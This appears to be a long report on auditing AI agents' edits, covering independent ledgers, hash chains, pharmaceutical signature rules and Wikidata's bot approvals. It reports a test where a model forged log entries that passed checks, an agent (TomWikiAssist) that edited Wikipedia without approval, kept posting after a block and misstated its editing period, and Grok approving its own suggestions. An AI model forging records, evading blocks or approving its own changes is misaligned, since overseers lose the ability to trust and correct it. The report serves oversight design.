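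An agent's log can still contradict the claim that every change was approved, if it contains a change that nobody approved. An auditor who accepts some risk of error might also trust software with a good history of keeping complete logs, but somebody must have established that history by comparing earlier logs with another record.

Logs also lose entries by accident. Jing's log lost them when several programs wrote at the same time. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found another cause in SWE-agent, a widely used harness (the software that runs an agent, carries out its tool calls and usually writes its log). SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several together, the harness refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the log looked complete but was missing replies refused for this reason or one other.

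### A second record, compared in both directions

The remedy is a record that the agent does not write and cannot change. For the melting points, the database could log every write it carries out. Copies of the table taken before and after the agent's work would also show what changed.

Let *A* be the set of changes in the agent's log and *D* the set in the database's log. The auditor looks for differences in both directions:

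- Changes in *D* but not in *A* took effect without the agent logging them. The forty-first row would appear here.
- Changes in *A* but not in *D* may have failed, or the agent's software may have invented them. They may also have reached the table by a route that the database does not log.

The auditor should compare the rows and values in the agent's log with those in the database's log, because the number of entries could match even if the agent omitted one change and invented another. Even a perfect match supports the claim that the agent's log is complete and accurate only if no change can bypass the database's log. An agent with administrator rights could turn that log off, and someone with access to the underlying database file might replace the file without the database recording a write.

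Dai and colleagues measured how well this kind of comparison works. They kept a ledger outside the harness that recorded its messages to and from the model, the processes it started and the files it changed. They then took a set of harness logs and removed, rewrote or invented one item in each. They also asked people and models to spot such alterations from the log alone.

| Method | Altered logs detected | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
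|---|---|---|
| Three people reading each log, by majority | 37% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 reading each log | 49% | 5% |
| Comparison with the outside ledger | 97% (64 of 66) | 0% (0 of 84) |

The readers' results and the ledger's come from different sets of logs, but the gap between them is too large for that to explain much of it. The researchers fixed the comparison rules before the ledger's logs existed, so the ledger's result is good evidence that the method works on new logs.

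In an earlier round, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs when it used only the exemptions named in advance. Harnesses legitimately write some text of their own, and adding exemptions for that text left only one unaltered log flagged. A laboratory can expect similar false alarms, and a similar need to add exemptions, when it first compares its agent's log with its database's log.

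The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass. It failed in all 65 attempts with newly written text but succeeded in all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from the log, because the rules allowed one ledger entry to count as evidence for any number of log entries. When the researchers limited each ledger entry to one log entry, all 50 further attempts failed. The stricter rule also wrongly flagged two of 21 unaltered logs from one harness. Jing's single-use approvals solve a similar problem.

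These runs lasted at most seven minutes and covered five harnesses. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps an outside record, so an organisation that wants one must set it up.

### Evidence that a person approved this exact change

The agent's log contained a confirmation, under the account of a user named Alvarez, for the e-mail that contradicted the firm's claim. The confirmation did not satisfy the policy because the agent's own interface had recorded it and no grant from the authorisation server supported it. The policy requires a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's digest, includes a signed-in person's approval from before the e-mail is sent, and is still valid when the e-mail is sent. The auditor can compare the recipient and digest in such a grant with those the gateway recorded independently.

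For the melting points, the approval record should contain the curator's account, the time, and a digest of the complete change, covering the table, the forty row numbers, and the old and new values. The auditor can rebuild the change from the database's log, compute its digest, and check whether it matches the one in the approval record. One approval can cover all forty rows, since Zhao and colleagues allow a person to approve a batch as long as the grant lists its contents.

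An approval can pass this check even if it is a self-approval. For the compliant e-mail, the agent's log lists Alvarez as the agent's user, and Alvarez also approved the grant. As with Jing's design, the laboratory would have to add its own rule against self-approval, and its auditor would have to compare the user's name with the approver's.

The proofs by Zhao and colleagues also assume that an approval recorded under a signed-in account came from the account's holder. This assumption fails if an agent on the curator's computer uses her login to approve a change.

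### What a hash chain can show

Many systems offer tamper-evident logs as proof of what an agent did. They usually rely on a hash chain, in which each entry's digest also depends on the digest before it. For entry *i*,

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), entry *i*)

A real hash function, *H*, makes it impractical to find a different entry that gives the same result. For illustration, suppose *H* multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds a number that stands for the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from *h*(0) = 0 and has four entries:

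1. The agent opens the table (12).
2. The agent proposes 100 °C for row 7 (31).
3. The curator approves (45).
4. The agent writes the value (20).

So *h*(1) = 12. For *h*(2), 7 × 12 + 31 = 115, which becomes 15, and so on. The table shows what happens if somebody alters entry 2 to 32, removes it, or never writes an entry for another change.

| Log | *h*(1) | *h*(2) | *h*(3) | *h*(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
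| Original | 12 | 15 | 50 | 70 |
| Entry 2 altered | 12 | 16 | 57 | 19 |
| Entry 2 removed | 12 | 29 | 23 | none |
| The agent also changes row 41 but never logs it | 12 | 15 | 50 | 70 |

The alteration and the removal both change the final digest, but the unlogged change to row 41 leaves every digest as it was.

The auditor also needs to get the final digest, 70, from someone other than the log's writer. Otherwise the writer could alter entry 2, recompute the later digests and hand over a consistent chain ending in 19. The writer could also remove just the last entry, which would leave a valid chain ending in 50. For this reason, Dai and colleagues had a public timestamping service record the latest digest of their outside ledger.

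To test the chain's weakness, the researchers gave aider, a coding harness, a hash chain over its own log. They made it omit a model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs, but the outside ledger exposed every omission and invention.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) ranks a log's protection in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and digitally signed. A signature lets an outsider verify the entries without relying on the system that wrote them. But a signed log is no better than an unprotected one at revealing a change that nobody recorded.

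### Protecting the log under AU-9

Control AU-9 in NIST's catalogue requires an organisation to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert designated staff when it detects any of these. NIST lists enhancements that an organisation can add:

- store the records on a physically separate system
- protect them cryptographically, for example with signed digests
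- let only some privileged users manage logging
- require two people to approve moving or deleting records
- give chosen users read-only access

NIST connects the limit on who manages logging to AC-5, its separation-of-duties control, because a privileged user under audit could suppress logging or alter the records. The laboratory could send the database's log to a separate server where the agent has no account and the researcher and curator have read-only access.

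AU-9 protects existing log entries, while AU-5 covers logging failures. AU-5 requires an alert and lets the organisation choose a further response, such as shutting the system down. For a shared table, the database should refuse writes until the log works again, because any change made in the meantime would have no independent record.

### What each entry should contain

The agent's software is the best source for only a few of the fields an auditor needs:

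| Field | Example | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | The researcher | Identity service |
| Agent | The agent's own account | Identity service |
| Model and tool versions | The exact model, and the version of the editing tool | Agent's software |
| Target | Melting point in row 7 | Database |
| Old and new value | 212 and 100 | Database |
| Approval | The curator's account, the time and the digest of the approved change | Approval system |
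| Time | When the write took effect | Database |

Each entry also needs an identifier that the other systems' logs share, so that an auditor can connect them.

Nian and colleagues prove that nobody can determine from a log whether an agent followed a policy if every relevant entry lacks a field the policy depends on. For example, if the laboratory never records who requested a change, an auditor cannot tell from the log whether the requester also approved it, no matter how many entries there are.

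It is easy to forget to log the old value, but without it the auditor cannot check the conversion and the laboratory cannot undo it from the log. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an early draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), includes an example record with the agent, the person it acted for, the target, the operation, the authorisation and the time, but neither the old value nor the new one. Under the draft's proposal, the service that carries out a request records it "as observed at the boundary, not as reported by the Agent".

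The agent's developer and the organisation that deploys it share responsibility for the log. The developer should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected, and should let users inspect what the agent did for them. The deployer should fit the logging to its own use, protect the log against tampering and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the system that coordinates them should keep their logs consistent. The reasoning is useful for finding the cause of a mistake, but it is weak evidence of what happened because it comes only from the agent.

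### Privacy and storage

Logging adds little delay, but the storage it needs can matter more. Nian and colleagues report that a program that checked each tool call and wrote a signed, hash-chained record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes seconds to respond. In the test with rules fixed beforehand, the outside ledger needed at least 1.08 times the space of the logs it checked. In practice it took up 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the researchers kept each version.

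Privacy is harder to protect because a full log may contain everything a person typed to the agent and everything the agent read. NIST suggests limiting personal information in audit records to what a privacy assessment has identified as necessary. Zhao and colleagues likewise advise that the second record keep only the fields the decision rule needs, but they do not otherwise discuss privacy.

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose storing a digest in the shared log and keeping the content elsewhere under tighter control, or encrypting the content so that only a chosen auditor can read it. Even a digest reveals that something happened and when. It gives little protection to a short value such as a melting point, because anyone can compute the digest of every plausible value and see which one matches. If somebody deletes the content, an auditor cannot tell from the digest alone what changed.

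The laboratory can log some things in less detail than others. Forty old and new values take up little space and contain no personal information, so it should keep every write in full for as long as it keeps the table. It could store the researcher's conversations with the agent separately, let fewer people read them and delete them sooner. The auditor could still establish what changed and who approved it, but might no longer be able to find out why the researcher asked for the change.

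## Clinical and pharmaceutical records: who may sign

A laboratory can decide for itself who approves changes to its table of melting points. Companies that make medicines or test them on people have less freedom, because regulators set rules for their audit trails, access checks and signatures. Most of these rules were written before AI agents existed, on the assumption that a human is responsible for every signature.

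### What 21 CFR Part 11 requires

The main US rule is Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 1997. It sets the conditions under which the FDA accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper and ink. The text, which the US government publishes online in eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), includes these requirements:

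- The system must keep a time-stamped audit trail of every operator action that creates, changes or deletes a record. "Record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information."
- The system must check that only authorised individuals can use it, sign a record or alter one.
- A signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as authorship, review or approval.
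- Each signature must belong to one individual, whose identity the organisation has verified. Nobody else may ever use it.
- The system must link each signature to its record, so that nobody can transfer it to another record by ordinary means.

Stating what each signature means lets an auditor distinguish the author's signature from the approver's. But Part 11 does not require two different people, so a company could comply with it even if one person signed a record as both author and approver. Other FDA regulations determine who has to approve what.

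Part 11's link between signature and record is also weaker than approval binding. It prevents someone from moving a signature to a different record, but Part 11 does not state that a later edit cancels the signature.

According to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a software vendor's guide, the FDA uses discretion in enforcing certain Part 11 provisions on validation (testing that a system works as intended), audit trails, and keeping and copying records. The guide does not list the signature rules among these provisions.

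### Can an agent sign?

Part 11 strongly suggests that an AI agent cannot sign records, though this is an inference because the rule does not mention AI agents or define "individual". It defines an electronic signature as symbols that an individual executes, adopts or authorises as the legally binding equivalent of their handwritten signature. An agent has no handwritten signature, and nobody can hold it to a legal commitment.

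Under another provision, signatures that don't rely on biometrics such as a fingerprint must "be used only by their genuine owners", so a person may not authorise an agent to apply hers, even though the word "authorised" seems to allow it. The organisation must also ensure that anyone else who tries to use such a signature needs the collaboration of at least two individuals, which applies separation of duties to forgery. If the owner saves her password where an agent can read it, the agent can apply her signature without any human collaborator.

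It is less clear whether an agent may change a record without signing it.

| Action by an agent | What Part 11 states | What follows for the agent (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in its own name | A signature belongs to one individual | Not allowed |
| Apply a person's signature | Only the genuine owner may use it | Not allowed, even with her permission |
| Alter a record | Only authorised individuals may do so | Unclear |
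| Propose a change | Nothing specific | Allowed, if an authorised person makes the change |

The rule on altering records, read literally, bars software from writing to a record on its own. That reading is probably too strict, because Part 11 elsewhere provides for checks on the devices that supply data. A more sensible reading is that software may write to a record if an authorised individual is responsible for what it does. A company that doesn't want to depend on this reading can have a person enter each change its agent proposes.

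### Sponsors, investigators and the ICH guideline

Clinical trials also follow Good Clinical Practice, a standard from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together medicines regulators and the drug industry. The current version is the *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), published by the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Its main provisions took effect in the EU in July 2025.

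The guideline divides control of the data between the sponsor, which is the company or institution responsible for the trial, and the investigator, who is responsible for the participants at a trial site. The sponsor should not change data that the investigator or a participant entered unless the investigator has agreed in advance and somebody documents the change and its justification. The sponsor also should not have exclusive control of the data, because it could then make changes that nobody could detect. This separation of duties between organisations matters because the sponsor often has a financial interest in the result. The same restrictions should apply to an agent that the sponsor uses, since the agent acts for the sponsor.

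E6(R3) accommodates agents more easily than Part 11 does. Under E6(R3), each correction should be attributed to the "person or computerised system" that made it, so the audit trail could name an agent. But access controls should also make actions attributable to an individual, and the guideline's definition of a signature, like the FDA's, requires an individual. A person must therefore still be responsible for the account the agent uses and provide any signature.

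In a blinded trial, participants and often staff do not know who is receiving the drug. The guideline asks organisations to set access permissions that preserve the blinding, but it does not discuss the risk from agents. An agent that works for both blinded and unblinded staff could reveal the treatment in an answer or in the reason it gives for a correction. The two groups need separate agents with no shared memory or files.

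After unblinding, the guideline allows changes to the data only in exceptional circumstances. The investigator should authorise them, and the sponsor should describe them in the trial report. Otherwise, someone who knows which participants received the drug could correct only the errors that make the drug look worse. An agent told to "find errors in the control group" could do the same without falsifying any values.

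### Correcting a participant's laboratory value

Suppose a study coordinator at a hospital enters a participant's blood potassium as 5.4 millimoles per litre, but the laboratory's report gives 4.5. Her agent finds the difference when it compares the trial database with the reports. Correcting the entry would replace a high value, a possible warning sign, with a normal one. If the agent had opened another participant's report by mistake, the change would hide a real problem.

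A careful site could handle the change in this way:

| Step | Who acts | What the audit trail keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Original entry | The coordinator | 5.4, her name, the date and time |
| Proposal | The agent, from its own account | The proposed 4.5, the report it used, and the coordinator as requester |
| Correction | The coordinator | 4.5 as the new value, 5.4 still readable, and the reason for the change |
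| Approval | The investigator | Her name, the date and time, the meaning "approval", and a link to the corrected record |

Before entering the correction, the coordinator opens the original report and checks that the participant code and the date match. The investigator does the same before she signs.

This procedure is stricter than the rules. Under E6(R3), the investigator should review and endorse the data at agreed milestones, such as an interim analysis, but does not have to sign each correction. Neither Part 11 nor the guideline's provisions on corrections would stop an investigator from asking an agent for a correction, entering it and approving it herself. A site that wants to prevent this has to write its own rule.

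If the sponsor's agent finds the error instead, it can raise a query for the site to check the value. EMA's text already provides for automated checks that do this. The sponsor's agent should not enter 4.5 itself unless the investigator agrees first.

Suppose that the coordinator, the investigator and the agent all use the investigator's login. The audit trail still contains the original 5.4 and the corrected value, but it attributes the entry, the proposal, the correction and the approval to one person. An inspector cannot tell whether the investigator ever looked at the laboratory's report. The site has also broken Part 11's rule that only a signature's owner may use it.

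Separate logins can fail in the same way if the agent can use the investigator's. Under Part 11, a person who signs several records in one continuous session must give all the components of her signature, such as a user name and password, for the first record, but only one of them for each later record. That component must be one that only she can use. If her browser has saved her password, an agent working in the same session could sign the remaining records in her name. The log alone could not show which signatures were hers, so she would have to check the records against the laboratory's reports and sign them again.

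### Europe's draft rules for medicine factories

The EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), which applies to the production of medicines, covers computerised systems in Annex 11 and will cover AI in a new Annex 22. Neither annex would govern the potassium correction, because that record belongs to a trial. For trials, EMA is preparing a separate annex on computerised systems and expected a mature draft in late 2026, according to its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting on data and AI.

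The new Annex 22 and the revision of Annex 11 are still drafts. The European Commission consulted on them from July to October 2025.

The 2011 version of Annex 11 applies until the Commission adopts a revision. The draft revision is 19 pages long, up from five (Clinical Leader, 2025), and drew around 2,900 comments. In April, Paris (2026) reported in *European GMP Regulations* that the drafting group had sorted the comments but still had to review them in detail.

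Annex 22 is further along. *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* reports that EMA's inspectors planned to send the Commission a final text by the end of 2026, and the June minutes give early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates, consulted jointly on the draft *Annex 22*. The draft covers critical uses of AI, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these uses, it permits only models that are static, meaning they do not continue learning during use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. *Annex 22* states that generative AI and large language models should not be used in critical applications. An agent that could alter a batch record would therefore almost certainly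 be excluded, because the change would directly affect data integrity.

Jing's test showed how inconsistent language models can be. But a deterministic model can still be inaccurate, so the draft also requires testing on independent data. Staff who have seen the test data should not help train the model. If an organisation is too small to separate the two groups, someone who may have seen the test data can work on training only alongside a colleague who has not.

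The draft still allows language models for non-critical work, where qualified staff must take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable. Under its other provisions on human review, a company may test a model less thoroughly if the model advises a person who makes the decision. The company must describe that person's responsibility, keep records of the reviews, and monitor how consistently the person performs. Depending on the risk, somebody may have to check every output.

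This requires more than having a person click "approve". It treats the reviewer as a part of the process with its own error rate, and the company has to watch for the loss of attention that Anthropic found among its testers.

Even a careful reviewer can miss an error that shows up only across many records. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of production problems. A quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. When the client compared several months of ratings by site, it found that the tool had always rated one site's problems medium or low. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, and it gave lower ratings when words such as "sterile" were missing, but this site did packaging. Bhandari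 does not name the client or give figures, so the case is only an illustration, but it is a good reason to review an agent's changes in aggregate as well as one at a time.

EMA is reconsidering the exclusion of language models. Many commenters on the draft wanted rules based on risk instead of a ban on particular technologies. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) describes a workshop scheduled for 30 June and 1 July to gather evidence on guardrails. The agency asked experts how much human oversight a company would still need with guardrails in place, and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits regardless of guardrails and oversight. The final annex could therefore be more permissive than the draft. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online still described the text as a consultation draft.

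### The FDA's objection to agent-written records

On 2 April 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, to a maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan. The company had told inspectors that it used AI agents to create product specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each product.

The FDA objected because the company had not reviewed these documents for accuracy and compliance with the agency's manufacturing rules, not because it had used AI to draft them. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, likewise reported an attorney's view that the letter does not mean the agency is against AI. If the company resumes production, any output from an agent must be "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of its quality unit, the part of a drug company responsible for approving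 or rejecting such documents. A second AI model could not fill this role, however accurate it was.

The letter also describes what the FDA called overreliance on AI. Purolea had sold drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which means showing that it reliably produces what it should. When inspectors pointed this out, the company replied that it had not known of the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. To catch this sort of error, a reviewer has to check what the agent wrote and also know the rules well enough to notice what is missing.

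The FDA's warning letter about herpes products was its fourth to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). Asa Waldstein, a compliance consultant, called it the first to detail the technology's flaws in quality systems.

The letter is a limited precedent. Inspectors also found insects and filth in the factory, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes, so the letter does not show how the FDA would treat a well-run company whose only fault was an unreviewed document. The FDA based its objection on the duties of the quality unit and did not cite Part 11. The letter therefore supports the need for human approval but does not settle whether an agent may alter a record under its own name.

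### Does all this make corrections too slow?

These rules can delay a correction, and the delay can do harm. While the false potassium value of 5.4 stands, a doctor might order an unnecessary test or withdraw the participant from treatment. An agent might find 200 discrepancies in an afternoon, and an investigator who has to open a report for each one could take days to approve them and may stop reading carefully long before the end.

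The usual answer is to scale the controls to the risk. E6(R3) calls for timely corrections and for systems proportionate to the risks to participants and to the reliability of the results, and it directs sponsors to focus their quality checks on the more critical data. FDA training slides on the guideline also call for "risk-proportionate processes". If 190 of the 200 discrepancies concern date formats and ten concern laboratory values, the investigator could check the ten individually and approve the rest as one batch after looking through the list and opening a sample of the originals.

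Part 11 has no exception that lets an agent sign low-risk records or lets colleagues share a signature when they are busy. A site can reduce how many signatures it requires and how much checking goes into each, but the signer must still be the individual named.

If the agent decides which of its own corrections are low-risk, it also decides which ones receive close review, and a mistake about the potassium value could end up in the low-risk batch with the dates. The site can prevent this by listing the critical fields before the trial starts and having the database send every change to those fields to the investigator, however the agent classifies it.

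## Wikidata: approving the task instead of each edit

Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia, is a public database that anyone can edit, and changes appear as soon as somebody saves them. It holds structured facts, such as the melting point of a compound, which researchers, Wikipedia and commercial services like Apple's Siri reuse. Bots, which are programs that edit automatically, have worked there since its launch in October 2012. Wikidata's volunteers approve a bot's operator and task in advance and correct mistakes after publication, instead of approving each edit as a careful hospital might do with corrections to trial records.

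Bots have made most of Wikidata's edits. *Approving Automation* (Farda-Sarbas, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) cites a study by Steiner that put their share at 88%. That figure is unofficial and at least seven years old, so the share today could be quite different.

### How a bot gets permission

Farda-Sarbas and colleagues describe the process as follows:

1. The operator creates a separate account for the bot, normally with "bot" in its name.
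2. She opens a public request that names the bot and its operator, describes the task and any sources of data, and links to the code.
3. She often has to make between 50 and 250 test edits.
4. Other users discuss whether Wikidata needs the task and whether the bot performs it properly.
5. An administrator (a user who can block accounts and delete pages) or a bureaucrat (a user who can grant permissions) closes the request. If the answer is yes, a bureaucrat marks the account as a bot.

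A substantial change to the task requires a new request. Operators still apply separately for each task. In January 2026, for example, Wikidata (2026) listed a request for AmeisenBot 3 to use items' existing statements to add descriptions, and possibly labels and aliases, to those items.

It is less clear whether people may decide requests for their own bots. Farda-Sarbas and colleagues mention no rule that stops an administrator from closing the request for her own bot. A bureaucrat would still have to mark the account, so a second person is involved unless the operator is also a bureaucrat. Wikimedia Commons, the sister project for images and other media, lets bureaucrats close discussions in which they have already given an opinion, as long as they judge by policy and overall consensus. On the English Wikipedia, a Bot Approvals Group decides on the task and a bureaucrat then marks the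 account. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, an "uninvolved" bureaucrat decides who joins this group, but the policy does not explicitly bar members from approving their own bots.

Editors may well avoid self-approval by custom, and it would be hard to hide because an average of five people took part in each Wikidata request. A laboratory that copied the process with only two or three people would need a written rule against it.

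### What the volunteers refuse

Of 681 requests that Wikidata's volunteers decided between 2012 and 2018, they approved 600 (88%). The other 81 failed for these reasons:

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The operator was inactive or did not answer questions | 35 |
| The operator withdrew the request | 14 |
| Another bot or tool already did the task | 9 |
| The community opposed the task | 6 |
| The community did not trust the operator | 6 |
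| The task was not needed | 5 |
| Other | 6 |

About half of the failures (41 of 81) came from operators who stopped responding or whom others did not trust. Operators matter because someone has to clean up when a bot goes wrong. Phenobot, which was meant to correct species names, introduced errors that other users wanted rolled back, and its operator then disappeared for two years. When ElphiBot_3 had bugs, its three operators reversed the mistakes by hand, and the discussion was mainly about whether they could fix the cause.

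Task descriptions receive less scrutiny than this suggests. Farda-Sarbas and colleagues could not work out what 24 of the approved tasks were, and about half of those had extremely short or unclear descriptions.

### What a trial run can establish

Suppose the researcher discovers that an old import left 4,000 melting points on Wikidata in Fahrenheit but labelled as Celsius. She writes a script to convert them and makes *n* test edits, all of which turn out to be correct. If the script gets a share *p* of the values wrong, the chance of a clean trial is

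(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean trial is roughly 3/*n*. After 50 clean edits, the true error rate could therefore be as high as 6%, or 240 wrong values among the 4,000. After 250 clean edits, the limit is 1.2%, or 48 wrong values.

These limits hold only if the test edits are a random sample of the whole job and the reviewers notice every error. With a fixed script and a list of 4,000 values, the researcher can easily draw the random sample.

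Separation of duties still applies here, but to the task as a whole rather than to each edit. Someone other than the operator approves the conversion once, and then 4,000 changes take effect, most of which no second party has seen.

### Controls after approval

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, a bot should make at most 20 edits a minute unless it has explicit approval for more, and its operator must repair any damage it causes. Many bots have a stop button on their user page, and any administrator can block a bot that runs without approval or goes beyond its task. The site's software, not the bot, writes the page history, so editors can see what an account changed and restore earlier versions in bulk.

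A limit of twenty edits a minute allows 1,200 an hour. An editor who spent half a minute on each would need ten hours to check them, so the limit slows the damage but does not make full review realistic. Marking an account as a bot also hides its edits from the default list of recent changes on the English Wikipedia. Approval therefore reduces the attention each later edit receives, which is reasonable for a well-tested script but risky for anything less predictable.

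The approval is also more a social rule than a technical barrier. A protected branch on a code host blocks a change that lacks approval, whereas an unapproved bot can edit Wikidata until somebody notices it. While discussing one approval request, users found that the bot, VlsergeyBot, had already been running for hours without its bot mark and faster than even marked bots may edit. Hall and colleagues, whom Farda-Sarbas and colleagues cite, found that unidentified bots, even without language models, had made more than a million Wikidata edits that passed as human.

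### Wikipedia's new rules on language models

The main policy changes of 2025 and 2026 came from the English Wikipedia, which does not make rules for Wikidata. In August 2025, English Wikipedia editors agreed to let administrators delete obviously machine-written articles without the usual waiting period. On 24 November 2025, they adopted a guideline, quoted by Willison (2025), against using large language models to generate new articles from scratch. In March 2026, they extended it to rewriting existing articles, with exceptions for copy-editing and translation, according to Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026).

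The March guideline was partly a response to agents. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed it, told Reporters' Lab in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that "an AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day". The guideline lets people ask a model for refinements to their own writing and adopt some of them after review, provided the model adds no content of its own. This leaves a human as the author. But the guideline concerns the text of articles, so it does not settle whether an agent may correct a melting point on Wikidata, where the bot process remains the relevant control.

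Wikimedia's volunteers hold more varied opinions than the ban suggests. carwilb's *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* describes a North American conference where there was strong interest in experiments, including a short talk in favour of "release the bots".

In autumn 2026, the visual editor on all Wikipedias began to warn people who paste in text with traces of a major chatbot. The warning might make a careless person reconsider, but it will do little about an agent that submits its edits through the programming interface instead of the editor.

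### An agent that never asked

The best-documented case of an agent editing without approval is TomWikiAssist, an account that appeared on the English Wikipedia in early March 2026. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, it wrote several new articles and edited others, mostly about AI safety and long-term forecasting. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the style and flagged it on 6 March. The account then disclosed that it was an agent built with Claude and OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on its own. It also said on its user page that it took responsibility for checking its content.

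The bot policy assigns that responsibility to a human operator, whom the bot's page must identify. The agent later gave a name for its operator without being asked. This created a new problem for editors, because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing people's identities and nobody could be sure the name was right.

Editors tried two ways of stopping the agent. One editor posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped posting. Another editor then blocked the account. Blocked users can usually still write on their own discussion page, and when the agent resumed there about a week later, the string no longer worked. The code's public history suggested that the operator had changed the code since then. The agent used the page to complain about the editors' conduct, and they removed its access to that page too. The block kept working because Wikipedia's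 software enforced it, whereas the string relied on a weakness that the operator could remove.

In a blog post quoted by Gizmodo, the agent conceded that it had not filed for approval and that the block was fair. It wrote that it had been told to edit Wikipedia but had chosen the articles itself, and that no human had approved its changes. Its claim that it had been editing "for weeks" does not fit The Wikipedian's dates, but the editors also found that it lacked approval.

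On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It had edited a range of articles, ignored warnings and connected through home internet addresses that disguise where traffic comes from. They blocked it as well. An agent that wrote better and disclosed nothing might not have been caught, so these two cases are weak evidence of how many others there are.

More than 36 editors had been debating agents since February. Some thought that the existing rule on "bot-like editing" already covered them. Others objected that the rule applies to high-speed or high-volume editing, and an agent can edit as slowly as a person. They were right about that rule but overlooked the policy's definition of a bot, which depends on whether a human still needs to make decisions after launch. An agent that chooses its own articles meets that definition at any speed, but the editors lack a reliable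 way to detect one.

### Why a task description fits an agent badly

If TomWikiAssist's operator had applied, an honest description of the task would have been something like "choose articles and improve them". Nobody could have judged from 250 test edits how well that would go, because the agent picks its subjects as it works. Clean edits about long-term forecasting are not a random sample of what it might later write about medicine, so the 3/*n* limit does not apply.

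Other Wikimedia projects have long been wary of such descriptions. Wiktionary, the dictionary project, warns operators that a task of "any sweeping bulk edit I feel like" is unlikely to be approved. Wikimedia Commons accepts tasks as general as "uploading images", but it requires a new request for any significant new task. The operator of a script has to write new code for each new task, which gives her a natural moment to request approval. An agent can start a new task after a single sentence from its operator, or after misreading a page.

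An operator can also switch an agent to a different model without changing the description of its task. The old trial is then very weak evidence of the new model's error rate. Wikipedia's bot policy lets operators make small changes without new approval, which is sensible for a bug fix, but a new model ought to require a new trial.

Wikipedia's policy already has a rule that would exclude most open-ended agents. Unsupervised bots should not make changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling. The policy allows exceptions if the community has accepted a known rate of false positives, or if the operator can show that there will be none, for instance by running the bot once through a complete list of changes. The researcher's 4,000 conversions could qualify under the second exception. The list would show each item with its old and new value, and the agent could help prepare it without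 deciding anything during the run. This comes close to approval binding if the bot makes exactly the changes on the list.

People have suggested other narrow roles. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss, but "we would not let it edit directly" (AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*). At Wikimania (2026), the Wikimedia movement's conference, a Swiss teacher presented Patrouille-IA, which uses a small Claude model to look for vandalism in people's changes to a French dictionary for teenagers. This task is much easier to state and test than "improve articles", because editors can count how often the model misjudges a change.

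Under Wikipedia's policy, an edit that a person directs a bot to make should preferably go through that person's own account using OAuth, a standard for delegated access. If the bot uses its own account, it must publicly name the person, verify their identity by a method that is hard to fake, and serve only people competent to direct it. These rules keep the requester visible, much as GitLab does, but they don't provide an independent approver.

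Even a narrow task description does not restrict an agent unless the agent's permissions match it. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that staff at the volunteer-run chat network assume a language model may, for no good reason, take any action its harness allows. People kept deploying agents there despite the network's policy, and e-mails from several of them suggested that they thought it did not apply to their software. For the melting points, matching permissions would mean an account that can change only one property on the listed items. Reviewers could then approve what the agent can do, which they can check, rather than what its operator expects it to do.

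### Speed, and errors that escape

The advantage of approving tasks is throughput. One discussion among five people can approve thousands of edits, and Wikidata could not have grown as it did if someone had to read each one. Because the requests, edit histories and blocks are public, anyone who finds a wrong value can trace it to an account and usually to a named operator.

Approving every change doesn't guarantee quality either. Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-generated rival to Wikipedia, has an approval step, but Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) found that the chatbot Grok now submits most of the suggestions as well as approving them. An approved edit there may have had no independent review, whereas on Wikidata strangers can at least correct edits that nobody reviewed beforehand.

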